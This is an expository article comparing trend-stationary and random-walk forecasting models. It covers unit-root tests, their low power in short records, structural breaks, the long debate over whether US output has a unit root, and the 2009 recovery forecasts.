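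| True series and model used | Standard deviation | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-stationary, forecast as a random walk | Reported | 0.76 | 1.50 | 3.65 |
| Trend-stationary, forecast as a random walk | Actual | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| Random walk, forecast with a fitted line | Reported | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| Random walk, forecast with a fitted line | Actual | 0.93 | 1.63 | 3.81 |

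Ten years ahead, choosing the wrong model raises the actual error only from 1.34 to 1.65 doublings if the series is trend-stationary, and from 3.65 to 3.81 if it is a random walk. But in both cases the reported uncertainty is wrong by a factor of more than two. With a record this short, the choice of model affects the width of the interval much more than the accuracy of the central forecast.

Clements and Hendry fitted a linear trend and a random walk to the logarithm of British net national income from 1870 to 1993, and forecast the last 100, 75, 50 and 25 years. The trend's 95% intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. When they re-estimated the models year by year, the simple linear trend was the least accurate of four models for forecasts up to 50 years ahead. Trend-stationary models did better beyond 50 years, though on few observations.

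Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, ran a much larger check on 136 annual series covering about 150 years, including output growth, inflation and interest rates in up to 18 countries. They constructed 68% forecast intervals for the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. At ten years, random walk intervals for series that were probably stationary contained the outcome 95% of the time in the median case. For series that were probably non-stationary, random walk intervals contained it 70% of the time, close to the intended 68%, while intervals from a model with no persistence contained it only 13% of the time.

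Lunsford and West used growth rates for growing quantities such as output, so their study does not directly compare a trend line with a random walk in levels. It does show how wrong assumptions about persistence affect forecast intervals. Assuming too much persistence gave intervals that were safe but too wide to be informative. For the stationary series, they were typically 6.6 times as long as those of the no-persistence model. Assuming too little persistence gave intervals that missed the actual outcome most of the time. No model was well calibrated at a 50-year horizon.

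When a series falls between the two models, the wrong one can give the better central forecast. In Clements and Hendry's simulations of a trend-stationary series with φ = 0.9, a random walk with drift forecast more accurately than the true model when there were fewer than 50 observations. The random walk requires estimating only the drift, whereas the true model requires estimating a level, a slope and φ. When the true series was instead difference-stationary with θ = −0.9, so that only a tenth of each shock lasted, a fitted line forecast more accurately when there were fewer than 100 observations.

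Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, simulated trend-stationary series with growth and shocks like those of American output. With φ = 0.99, a random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the true model until the record reached about 600 observations. With φ = 0.5, the trend-stationary model was always more accurate. Estimates of φ from short records tend to be too low, and a few exceed one, which makes the forecast grow without bound. Fixing φ at one avoids both problems. Diebold and Kilian's rule of thumb is to forecast from changes when the record is short or moderately long and the series looks highly persistent.

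All these intervals also depend on the forecaster's choice of a single model. Chatfield describes Draper's study of ten models that predicted oil prices from data up to 1980. The models' forecasts for 1990 often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total forecast variance to uncertainty about the future within a chosen model, the part analysts normally report.

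### Where the forecast starts

The central forecasts also differ, because the trend-stationary forecast starts from the trend line and the random walk forecast starts from the latest value. Suppose the first six of the seven observations lie exactly on the line, at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 doublings, and the seventh is 12.5 instead of 12.

| Years ahead | Original line | Refitted line | Random walk with drift |
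|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 33.3 |

The high last value raises the random walk forecast's starting point by 0.5 doublings and its estimated drift from 2 to 2.08 doublings a year, which adds another 0.83 doublings over ten years. The refitted trend line also rises and steepens, but by less, because the fit also depends on the other six points. After ten years the two median forecasts are 0.57 doublings apart, a factor of about 1.5.

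An online textbook chapter, *Introduction to Forecasting*, describes the drift forecast as an extension of the straight line joining the first and last observations. The five values in between do not affect the central forecast. If the first observation were half a doubling too high, the estimated drift would be 0.08 doublings a year too low.

When deviations fade gradually, a trend-stationary forecast also depends on the latest value, but gives it less weight as the horizon lengthens. If the latest value is 0.5 above a known trend line and φ is 0.5, the forecast is 0.25 above the line next year and almost on it after five years. The two models' median forecasts therefore start close together and move apart as the horizon grows.

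Starting from the latest value can keep the average forecast error small even when a series is stationary. In *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, West and Lunsford (2025) found that the average error of repeated forecasts from a random walk without drift was generally one-tenth to one-half that of a suitable model fitted to levels. With one-period forecasts, each error is the next value minus the current one, so the errors add up to the final value minus the first. Dividing that difference by the number of forecasts gives a small average. Individual forecasts may still be less accurate, since positive and negative errors cancel in an average.

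### After a structural break

The starting point matters most when the trend has shifted. Suppose a series has grown along a line at 2 doublings a year for a long time, then jumps one doubling above that line and continues at the old pace. If a forecaster keeps using the old line, their forecasts will be one doubling too low in every later year. A forecaster who uses a random walk misses the jump, but their next forecast starts from the new level and is correct on average.

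Hendry and Clements (2001), in *Economic Forecasting*, explain this advantage with a similar example. A lasting shift in the level of a series produces one unusual change, after which the changes return to normal. A forecast built from changes therefore recovers by itself. The trend-stationary model recovers only when its coefficients change, and until then it forecasts that the gap will soon close. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that any model that returns to a fixed equilibrium has this weakness. It keeps forecasting a return to the old equilibrium, so its errors have the same sign year after year, even if it was exactly right before the break.

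Refitting the trend line corrects its forecast slowly when the record is long. If only the last of 100 observations is above the old line, refitting raises the forecast for the next year by 0.04 doublings, when it should rise by one. The random walk forecast is 0.01 doublings too high, because the jump in the last observation slightly raises the estimated drift.

That effect on the drift is serious in a short record. If the jump comes in the eighth and latest observation, it raises the average change by a seventh of a doubling. The random walk forecast is then too high by 0.14 doublings for the next year, 0.43 for three years ahead and 1.43 for ten. The refitted line is too low by 0.5 for the next year and 0.33 for three years ahead, and too high by 0.25 for ten. Starting from the latest value still improves next year's forecast, but at longer horizons the error from the distorted drift can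 outweigh that benefit. A forecaster who recognises the jump as a one-off can avoid this error by leaving it out when estimating the drift.

A change in slope is harder for both models. If growth rises from 2 to 3 doublings a year, the old trend line is too low by one doubling after one year, two after two years, and so on. A random walk with the old drift, restarted from the latest value each year, is too low by one doubling every time. Hendry and Clements note that forecasts which repeat the latest change adapt quickly, since they replace the drift as well as the level. However, they are much noisier. In the trend-stationary example, the error of such a forecast would have a standard deviation of 1.22 doublings one year ahead, against 0.65 for the fitted line.

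Castle and colleagues compare these methods to insurance, because the forecaster accepts larger errors in ordinary times to avoid a long run of errors in the same direction after a break. They also point out that a mismeasured latest value affects a forecast in the same way as a shift in the series. In the seven-observation example, if the extra 0.5 doublings in the last value were a recording error, the random walk forecast would carry all of it forward and also overestimate the drift.

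Starting from the latest value protects a forecast only against breaks that have already happened. Hendry and Clements stress that no method is robust to a break that comes after the forecast. A forecaster who updates every year can recover quickly, but a ten-year forecast made today cannot adjust if the trend shifts in year three. Unlike the trend-stationary interval, the random walk's wider interval makes some allowance for future breaks, because the model includes a permanent shock, which is a small shift in level, in every period.

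## Can the data tell the models apart?

Choosing the wrong model can make a forecast's reported uncertainty wrong by a factor of two or more, but a few dozen observations rarely show which model is right. A good straight-line fit is almost no evidence for the trend-stationary model, and formal tests usually miss a return to trend unless it is very fast.

### Why a good straight-line fit proves little

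A random walk without drift has no trend, yet a straight line often fits one fairly well. Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (1984), found that regressing such a series on time gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the record is. This is because the series wanders further as it lengthens, and the fitted line follows it.

Nelson and Kang also found that deviations from the line vary only about 14% as much as the original series. This is compatible with an R² of 0.44 because R² measures variation around the series' average, while the 14% seems to be based on variation around the starting value. If shocks have a variance of one, the average squared distance of T values from the starting point is about T/2, and their average squared distance from the fitted line is about T/15, or 13% of that.

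The usual significance test is just as misleading. It divides the estimated slope by its reported standard error and declares a trend if the ratio is above about 2 or below about −2. For a random walk with T observations, the true standard deviation of the slope estimate is about √(1.5T) times the reported one. With 100 observations it is about 12 times as large, the same as in Clements and Hendry's simulation, and the test declares a trend in roughly 87% of samples instead of the intended 5%. With 25 observations the rate is about 73%, so a longer record makes the error more likely. Nelson and Kang report that a standard correction for correlated deviations removes only part of the bias.

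A random walk with drift fits a line even better. With a drift of 2 doublings a year and shocks of 0.71 doublings, seven yearly observations typically give an R² of about 0.99. The R² of at least 0.96 for METR's task horizons is therefore compatible with either model.

Removing the fitted line from a random walk also creates false cycles. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, calculated that the deviations tend to form waves lasting 0.83 of the length of the record. In 24 months of data, an analyst could easily mistake the resulting wave of about 20 months for a series returning to its trend. Two unrelated random walks can also appear related. Lecture notes from Reed College describe simulations by Granger and Newbold in which regressing one such series on another gave a significant result 76% of the time.

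Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out the theory behind such simulations and showed that standard F tests discriminate poorly between a trend and a random walk, but that the Durbin-Watson statistic is informative. The statistic is the sum of squared changes in the deviations from trend, divided by the sum of the squared deviations. With T observations, it is about 2 if the deviations are independent and roughly 15/T if the series is a random walk. The random-walk value is therefore about 0.15 with 100 observations but 0.6 with 25, which makes the two cases harder to distinguish in short series. Deviations that fade slowly give values in between.

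### The Dickey-Fuller test

In 1979 the statisticians Dickey and Fuller published a formal test for a unit root. It checks whether a series grows more slowly than usual when it is above its trend line and faster when it is below, which happens in a trend-stationary series but not in a random walk.

Suppose that a share φ of each deviation from the line a + bt survives into the next period. Writing the deviation as y(t) − a − bt and rearranging gives

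change(t) = c + gt + πy(t−1) + e(t),

where π = φ − 1, g = b(1 − φ) and c = a(1 − φ) + φb. The null hypothesis, which the test keeps unless the data contradict it strongly enough, is a unit root. In that case π and g are both zero, c equals b, and the equation is the random walk with drift. If the series is trend-stationary, π is negative.

The analyst estimates the equation by least squares, divides the estimate of π by its standard error, and rejects the unit root if this ratio is far enough below zero. The cut-off for a one-sided 5% test in an ordinary regression, about −1.7, would reject a true unit root far too often. Even for a true random walk, the estimate of φ tends to be below one. According to the textbook chapter *Nonstationarity I*, it averages about 1 − 5.3/T, or 0.79 with 25 observations, and fitting a trend line lowers it further. Ordinary tables also assume that the ratio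 becomes normally distributed in large samples, which never happens under a unit root because the explanatory variable y(t−1) is itself a random walk whose spread keeps growing.

The test therefore needs its own table of critical values, which Fuller published in 1976 for a regression with a constant and a trend.

| Observations | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −3.24 | −3.60 | −4.38 |
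| 50 | −3.18 | −3.50 | −4.15 |
| 100 | −3.15 | −3.45 | −4.04 |
| Very many | −3.12 | −3.41 | −3.96 |

For example, an analyst with 25 observations might estimate φ at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.17. The estimate suggests that deviations halve every period, and the ratio is −0.5/0.17 = −2.9. By ordinary tables, this would be strong evidence against a unit root, but by Fuller's table it isn't significant even at the 10% level.

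The analyst also has to decide which other terms to include in the regression. A growing series needs the trend term gt. Campbell and Perron explain that without it, the equation can fit steady growth only if π is zero, so the test finds a unit root in a series that has none, and does so more reliably as the sample grows. Unnecessary trend terms, however, make the test less able to reject a false unit root. An unmodelled structural break also biases the test towards finding a unit root, so Perron devised versions that allow for breaks.

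Most applications add past changes to the right-hand side of the regression to absorb short-run patterns, such as good quarters tending to follow one another. Including too few of these terms distorts the false rejection rate, while including too many uses up data. Campbell and Perron recommend starting with a generous number and dropping the longest lag until the longest one left is significant.

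### A test with the opposite null hypothesis

The Dickey-Fuller test takes a unit root as its null hypothesis and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong. In 1992 Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published the KPSS test, which takes trend-stationarity as the null instead. They model the series as the sum of a linear trend, stationary deviations and a random walk. Under the null hypothesis, the random walk's shocks have zero variance.

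The analyst fits a line and calculates a running total S(t) of the deviations from it. If the deviations soon change sign, the running total stays small. In a random walk they stay on one side for long stretches, and the total builds up. The test statistic is

[S(1)² + S(2)² + … + S(T)²] / (T²λ²),

where λ² is the long-run variance of the deviations, meaning their variance plus twice the covariances between deviations one period apart, two periods apart and so on. With a fitted trend, a value above 0.146 rejects trend-stationarity at the 5% level, and one above 0.216 rejects it at the 1% level.

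λ² is the difficult part because the analyst must choose how many covariances to include. With too few, slowly fading deviations look like a random walk. In *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends*, a survey of the field, Stock (1994) warns that tests of this kind can reject trend-stationary series far too often if neighbouring deviations are strongly correlated. These tests can also miss unit roots.

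If one test rejects and the other doesn't, both results favor the same model. If both reject, the series may fit neither model, perhaps because of a structural break, or one of the rejections may be false. If neither rejects, the data are compatible with both models, but an analyst who ran only the Dickey-Fuller test would misreport the series as having a unit root, and one who ran only KPSS would misreport it as trend-stationary.

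Tests on American output have produced two of these outcomes. *Further Investigation of the Uncertain Unit Root in GNP* applied both kinds of test, with critical values simulated from plausible models of each type. The results for postwar quarterly data were inconclusive. In annual data for 1869–1986, the tests rejected the unit root but not trend-stationarity. The annual result depends partly on the early figures, which statisticians had interpolated. Campbell and Perron note that linear interpolation may bias the test towards rejecting a unit root.

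### How often the tests miss a return to trend

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Stock puts the power of the Dickey-Fuller test at 0.19 for a trend-stationary series with 100 observations and φ = 0.9. Deviations from trend in such a series have a half-life of under seven periods, so the record covers about 15 half-lives. Even so, the test fails to detect the return to trend about four times out of five. A theoretically better test has a power of only 0.27.

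Campbell and Perron simulated 5,000 series of 100 observations for each of several values of φ. Their version of the test rejected a unit root in 14% of cases when φ was 0.95, 29% when it was 0.9, 70% when it was 0.8 and 96% when it was 0.5. These rates slightly overstate the test's power, since it rejected a unit root in 9% of true random walks instead of the intended 5%.

Many series that forecasters care about have only 15 to 50 observations. The theory behind Stock's figure gives a rough guide to the power of tests on these series, because power in that theory depends on the product T(1 − φ). A test has about the same power with 100 observations and φ = 0.9 as with 50 observations and φ = 0.8, because the product is 10 in both cases. The next table converts Campbell and Perron's results in this way.

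| Approximate rejection rate | φ with 100 observations | φ with 50 observations | φ with 25 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 29% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With 25 observations, the test would usually miss a return to trend that removes 40% of each deviation every period. With 15 observations, the 29% row corresponds to a φ of about 0.33, so the test would usually miss a return to trend even if it removed two-thirds of each deviation every period. The theory assumes large samples, so it is only approximate for records this short, but failing to reject a unit root with 15 or 25 observations is still very weak evidence for one.

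The tests also sometimes reject a unit root that exists. In Campbell and Perron's simulations of the θ model with θ = −0.5, where half of every shock is permanent, the Dickey-Fuller test wrongly rejected the unit root 28% of the time. A popular alternative by Phillips and Perron did so 77% of the time. Measurement noise also makes θ negative, so noisy data can produce a strong but false rejection.

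A range of plausible values for φ is more informative than whether a test rejects a unit root. Nelson and Plosser could not reject a unit root in 13 of their 14 American series. In *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in macroeconomic time series* (1991), Stock used their test results to calculate 90% confidence intervals for φ. Many of the intervals included both 1 and values well below it, so Nelson and Plosser's results were compatible with a unit root but not strong evidence for one.

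Glenn Rudebusch, an economist at the Federal Reserve, re-examined the same series in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series* (1990), using simulations to judge how informative the tests were in samples of that size. He later applied the approach to postwar American output per person. A trend-stationary and a difference-stationary model fitted the quarterly data about equally well, with errors of nearly the same size. A 1% surprise eventually changed output by about 1.6% in the difference-stationary model and had no lasting effect in the trend-stationary one. The models also differed in persistence over a few years, which matters for forecasting. Rudebusch simulated data from both and found that the Dickey-Fuller statistic for actual output was not unusual under either, so the test could not distinguish between them.

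### The argument that no test can succeed

Blough and Cochrane independently argued that every trend-stationary model has a nearly identical difference-stationary counterpart, and that no finite sample can tell the two apart. This objection is more basic than low power, which suggests a need for better tests or more data.

A series with independent deviations around a fixed line, with a standard deviation of one, looks almost the same as one from the θ model with θ = −0.99, in which 1% of every shock is permanent. Over 25 periods, the permanent parts add up to a random walk with a standard deviation of only 0.05, which the temporary deviations hide completely. Even if a longer record made the difference visible, a θ closer to −1 would hide it again. Similarly, a random walk looks almost the same as a trend-stationary series with φ = 0.999, in which more than 97% of a shock remains after 25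 periods.

A unit root series with θ = −0.99 and a series with independent deviations from trend produce almost identical data, so any test must reject the unit root at almost the same rate for both. If a test wrongly rejects no more than 5% of the time for every kind of unit root series, its power against independent deviations is therefore only about 5%. Campbell and Perron point out that making trend-stationarity the null hypothesis doesn't help, because the same argument applies.

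Nearly identical models give almost the same forecasts over any horizon that matters, so confusing them matters little to a forecaster. Christiano and Eichenbaum made the more damaging point that the data cannot separate even models whose forecasts differ widely within three years. They fitted several models to 151 quarters of postwar GNP. Using one difference-stationary model, they could reject trend-stationarity at about the 4% level, which looked like good evidence that shocks have lasting effects.

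Christiano and Eichenbaum then generated 2,000 artificial series from each of two trend-stationary models and repeated the test. The result was at least as strong as the one from the real data in 74% of the series from one model and more than a third of those from the other. The test was unreliable because it assumed a model slightly too simple to describe the series. When they generated data from the difference-stationary model instead, 37% to 47% of the tests found no evidence against trend-stationarity. Results that seemed to favour one kind of model could therefore also be explained by the other.

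Their paper's title asks whether economists know, and whether they care, if GNP has a unit root, and the whole abstract reads "No, and maybe not." The "maybe not" rests on models in which the behavior of households and firms depends on the mix of permanent and temporary shocks they face. Knowing that GNP has a unit root reveals little about that mix, because the permanent part can be arbitrarily small.

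A Bayesian analyst can calculate the odds of one model against the other instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The odds combine the analyst's starting assumptions with how well each model predicts the data. However, Stock notes that researchers have proposed quite different starting assumptions, which can substantially change the conclusion. One would expect this if the data contain little information on the question.

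### Using a test to choose a forecasting model

A test that often picks the wrong model can still help a forecaster if the model it picks forecasts well. To check this, Campbell and Perron forecast each of their simulated series 20 periods ahead with a trend line plus fading deviations, with a model of changes, and with whichever of the two a Dickey-Fuller test selected. The table shows the mean squared errors.

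| True series | Trend model | Model of changes | Test decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit root, 2% of each shock lasts | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.07 |
| Unit root, half of each shock lasts | 9.87 | 7.07 | 7.54 |
| Random walk | 34.3 | 25.2 | 25.6 |
| Trend-stationary, φ = 0.98 | 28.0 | 21.6 | 21.8 |
| Trend-stationary, φ = 0.9 | 9.54 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Trend-stationary, φ = 0.5 | 1.60 | 2.16 | 1.61 |

In the first row, the test wrongly rejected the unit root 98% of the time. With φ = 0.98, it missed the return to trend 90% of the time. Both errors improved the forecasts. When φ was 0.9, the test usually chose the model with slightly worse forecasts.

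Diebold and Kilian examined the same question more systematically, with 20,000 simulated samples for each setting, records of 25 to 1,000 observations and forecasts up to 100 periods ahead. They compared three strategies: always using a trend line, always using changes, and choosing between the two with a Dickey-Fuller test. Choosing with the test gave better forecasts than always using changes at almost every sample size and forecast horizon. Given enough data, the test seldom rejects a unit root when φ is close to one and nearly always rejects it when φ is 0.5, so in both cases it usually leads to the model that forecasts better.

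The comparison with always using a trend line was less one-sided. For annual data, Diebold and Kilian simulated records of 40 to 160 years. If φ was 0.97 or higher, testing first gave better forecasts at every length and horizon. If it was 0.9, testing first was better only up to about 70 observations, and if it was 0.5 the two methods tied. The trend line would have forecast better, but the test wasn't powerful enough to select it, when deviations were moderately persistent, the record was short or medium and the horizon was distant. A more powerful test would improve forecasts in those cases, though it could worsen them when φ is so close to one that the wrong model forecasts better.

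These results show that the choice of model clearly affects forecast accuracy, so the "maybe not" doesn't hold for forecasting. They don't show that a test can identify the right model in a very short record. With 15 or 25 observations the test rarely rejects its null hypothesis, so testing first usually means using a random walk by default. That default may be sensible, but it comes almost entirely from the choice of null hypothesis rather than from the data. Diebold and Kilian also measured only the accuracy of central forecasts, whereas in a short record the wrong model distorts the prediction interval more. Their simulated trends also had no structural breaks.

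### What adds to the evidence

Taking readings more often does surprisingly little to make up for a short record. Campbell and Perron summarise the finding of Shiller and Perron (1985), in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, that a test's power depends mainly on the number of years the data span and that extra readings within the same years add only marginally to it.

To learn whether deviations fade, an analyst has to follow several of them over time. More frequent readings over the same period only show the same few deviations in finer detail, so they help less than a longer record. The product T(1 − φ) reflects this. Ten annual observations with φ = 0.6 give a product of 4. Monthly readings over the same decade raise T to 120, but φ rises to 0.958 because much less of a deviation fades in a month than in a year, so the product is only 5.0. Daily readings bring it to 5.1. Ten more years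 of annual data would instead double the product from 4 to 8. However, older data are often worse, and a longer record is more likely to contain a structural break.

Pooling many series can make up for having few years of data. Suppose an analyst has 20 independent series and tests each at the 5% level with a power of only 0.19. Four or more rejections will occur less than 2% of the time if all the series are random walks, but 54% of the time if all are trend-stationary. The combined evidence is much stronger than any single test, but only if the series are independent and behave alike. Twenty national economies that share the same recessions provide much less evidence than 20 independent series.

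Hindcasts test how well each model forecasts later years from earlier data. In *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data*, Franses and Kleibergen (1996) used the 14 American series, extended to 1988. They fitted both models to data up to 1952, 1970 or 1976 and forecast the remaining years. For one-year-ahead forecasts, the difference-stationary model was significantly more accurate in 22 of the 42 comparisons and the trend-stationary model in one. When they forecast many years ahead from a single starting date, the difference-stationary model did better in 26 cases and the trend-stationary model in 10, but they could not test those differences for significance.

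The 42 comparisons are not independent, because the forecast periods overlap and several of the series measure nearly the same thing, such as total output and output per person. Franses and Kleibergen don't conclude that the series have unit roots. They think it more likely that trends shifted during the forecast years and that the model of changes adapted faster.

The rule for picking the winner of a hindcast also affects which model wins. Costantini and Kunst (2018) point out in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* that requiring a statistically significant improvement tends to favour the simpler model, much as a Dickey-Fuller test favours its null hypothesis.

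Long-range hindcasts also use up data quickly. If an analyst needs five years to fit a model, a 25-year record allows only two non-overlapping ten-year hindcasts. Researchers studying technology costs have therefore pooled hindcasts across dozens of technologies.

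## The dispute over national output

Economists have repeatedly tested national output for a unit root since Nelson and Plosser (1982) published *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*. They examined 14 annual American series that begin between 1860 and 1909 and end in 1970, including real GNP, employment, prices, wages and share prices. They could reject a unit root only for the unemployment rate.

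When Nelson and Plosser wrote, most economists treated output as fluctuating around a fixed trend, and many attributed the fluctuations to money and credit. Nelson and Plosser reasoned that monetary disturbances affect output only temporarily, so if much of the movement in output is lasting, much of it must come from "real" disturbances, such as changes in technology. This argument appealed to theorists of the 1980s who traced most recessions to technology.

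### From lasting shocks to technology

The conclusion depends on several claims, and a unit root test directly tests only the claim that output has a unit root. Nelson and Plosser's failure to reject a unit root was weak evidence for that claim, since Rudebusch later showed that the tests could not distinguish trend-stationary from difference-stationary models in series of that length.

A series can have a unit root even if 99% of each shock fades, so Nelson and Plosser also had to show that the lasting part of output's movements was large. They used the pattern of growth from year to year as evidence. A temporary boom raises growth when it arrives and lowers it when it fades, so if such booms dominated, high growth would tend to be followed by low growth. In the GNP data, the correlation between one year's growth and the next was positive, about 0.3, and there was little correlation at longer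 gaps. But this evidence can only rule out deviations that fade quickly. A boom of 5% that faded evenly over ten years would lower growth by half a percentage point a year, which is hard to detect in a series whose growth often swings by several points.

Later data have not settled the size of the permanent component either. Cushman (2016), in *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected*, split output from 1947 to 2007 into permanent and temporary components. The initial estimate put the standard deviation of the permanent shocks at 1.17 times that of the temporary ones. However, the method tends to classify slowly fading shocks as permanent, and correcting for this reduced the ratio to 0.42, with a very wide margin of error.

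The claim that monetary shocks fade was an assumption. A recession that begins with tight credit can do lasting damage if workers lose skills while unemployed or if firms cancel investment and research, an effect economists call hysteresis. Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015) examined 122 recessions in 23 countries over 50 years and found that output usually stayed below its earlier trend. This was often true even of recessions that central banks had deliberately caused to reduce inflation, which are hard to attribute to technology. The finding doesn't prove hysteresis in every case, since an oil shock or a financial crisis could cause both a recession and a lower trend.

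A "real" shock need not be technological. A wave of immigration permanently raises total output without any new technology, and lasting changes in working hours, taxes or energy supplies can also shift its level. Sumner (2014), in *The forces of evil easily triumph over Krugman and DeLong*, cites the economist Bennett McCallum for a more modest interpretation, in which both supply and demand shocks affect output, and the unit root mostly reflects the supply shocks, which tend to be very persistent. On this view, output can have a unit root even though weak demand causes many recessions.

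### A century of output per head

The first strong evidence against Nelson and Plosser came from longer records. DeLong and Summers (1988), in *On the Existence and Interpretation of the "Unit Root" in U.S. GNP*, used Christina Romer's revised estimates of early GNP to study output per head over a century. They rejected a random walk in favour of stationary deviations from a straight trend line. Shocks showed little persistence before the Second World War or over the century as a whole, but strong persistence after the war.

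DeLong and Summers suggested that economic policy might explain the difference. After the war, unemployment benefits and income taxes automatically cushioned spending in recessions, and governments actively managed demand. If these policies removed much of the temporary movement in output, the remaining shocks would be mostly lasting.

The earlier model of a random walk plus temporary noise shows how large this effect could be. When the temporary variance is twice the permanent variance, half of a typical surprise lasts. If policy cut the temporary variance by nine-tenths and left the permanent shocks unchanged, 85% of a typical surprise would last. An economist comparing the periods before and after the policy change would find much more persistence in the later one, even though technology and every other source of lasting change had behaved as before.

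Diebold and Senhadji (1996) also favoured trend-stationarity. They applied Rudebusch's simulation method, which had been inconclusive for postwar quarterly output, to annual data going back to the nineteenth century. The test result for actual output was typical of the trend-stationary model and very unusual for the difference-stationary one. They concluded that a long enough record can distinguish the two models, and that the distinction matters for forecasting because the models' long-range forecasts differ so much.

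Tests on long historical series give better evidence than another test on postwar data, but much of the early record is reconstructed from partial sources. Murray and Nelson argued in 2000 that joining data of different quality makes the tests reject true unit roots too often. They therefore used only postwar data, in which none of their four tests rejected a unit root. This avoids the less reliable early data but discards most of the evidence about slow returns to trend.

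Even within the postwar period, results depend on the years chosen. Menzie Chinn had found earlier quarterly data inconclusive and expected the same when he updated the analysis in *Interesting Econometric Result of the Day* (2009), but he rejected the unit root using data from 1967 to 2008. In 2011, Shelley and Wallace found that a test that rejected the unit root in data up to 2005 no longer did so once they added the recession of 2008–09.

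### Trends with a rare break

Pierre Perron proposed in 1989 that output follows a fixed trend that has shifted only once or twice. He allowed the level of most of Nelson and Plosser's series to drop once, at the crash of 1929, and the slope of postwar quarterly GNP to change once, at the oil shock of 1973. With these breaks, he rejected the unit root for most of the series. Campbell and Perron explain that rare "big shocks" change the trend permanently, while "regular shocks" arrive every period, and that the unit root question is whether the regular shocks also have permanent effects.

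An obvious objection to Perron's test is that he chose the break dates after seeing the data. The collapse after 1929 and the slower growth after 1973 are visible on any chart of American output. Random walks also produce stretches that look like breaks, so an analyst who picks the most striking one and then tests the series as if the date had been fixed in advance will reject true unit roots too often. Christiano made this criticism, as did Zivot and Andrews, who in 1992 published a test that allows for the search. They test every possible break date, keep the result least favourable to the unit root, and apply a stricter cut-off. For a trend with one change of slope, the 5% cut-off moves from about −3.95 to −4.42.

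The stricter test weakened Perron's case. With it, Zivot and Andrews could no longer reject the unit root in postwar quarterly GNP. They also found weaker evidence against a unit root in many of Nelson and Plosser's series, but they still rejected it for real GNP, nominal GNP and industrial production.

Similar tests on other countries gave mixed results. Cheung (1994), in *Aggregate output dynamics in the twentieth century*, studied output per head in the G7 countries from 1900 to 1990. An ordinary Dickey-Fuller test did not reject the unit root for any of them. From tests with estimated break dates, Cheung concluded that output in all seven fluctuates around a trend that shifted around the Depression in the United States, Canada and Britain, and around the Second World War in the other four. That conclusion is stronger than some of his results justify, because the tests that used the whole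 record and allowed one break clearly rejected the unit root only for the United States, Canada and Germany.

With so many tests available, some will reject a unit root by chance. Cushman counted 33 published tests on postwar American output, of which 12 rejected a unit root at the 5% level. If a series did have a unit root, ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time. Tests on the same data are far from independent, but even with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, the rate would be 16%. Cushman ran 42 tests on output up to 2007, used simulations to correct each for rejecting too often, and then calculated how unusual the whole set of results would be if output had a unit root. The results were not unusual enough to reject a unit root at the 5% level. One of his tests allowed a single change of slope at an estimated date. Its p-value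 was 0.022 using the published critical values, but between 0.10 and 0.21 using simulations.

For a forecaster, a trend with rare breaks is not really fixed. If a break comes on average once every 40 years, there is a 22% chance of at least one in the next decade, and the forecaster knows neither its size nor its direction. Perron's model takes past breaks as given and does not include future ones, so its prediction intervals are too narrow unless the forecaster adds an allowance for them. With that allowance, uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon, much as it does in a difference-stationary model.

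### The forecast of 2009

In early 2009, the argument moved from journals to blogs and concerned a testable forecast. The new Obama administration expected output to shrink that year and then grow unusually fast. Its Council of Economic Advisers justified this by writing that "a key fact is that recessions are followed by rebounds". The next table compares the administration's forecasts with two others, all from the Office of Management and Budget's *Updated Summary Tables* (2009). Blue Chip is a survey of private forecasters. The five-year totals compound the annual rates. The table's last two forecasts are simple random walk calculations that assume normal growth of 2.6% a year after 2009.

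| Real growth, % | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Total, 2008–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | −1.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 15.6 |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO), March | −3.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 12.4 |
| Blue Chip, April | −2.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Random walk after the White House's 2009 figure | −1.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Random walk after Blue Chip's 2009 figure | −2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.9 |

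The White House forecast implied that output would return almost exactly to a fixed trend. The White House's long-run growth rate was 2.6%, and output growing at that rate from 2007 would be 16.6% higher by 2013. Its estimate of 1.3% growth for 2008 and its forecasts for later years together give a rise of 17.1%. The CBO's March forecast also had four years of rapid recovery. The White House's *Economic forecasts and the Budget* (2009) defended the administration's figures for 2009 and 2010 as consistent with the CBO's once the effects of the new stimulus law were included.

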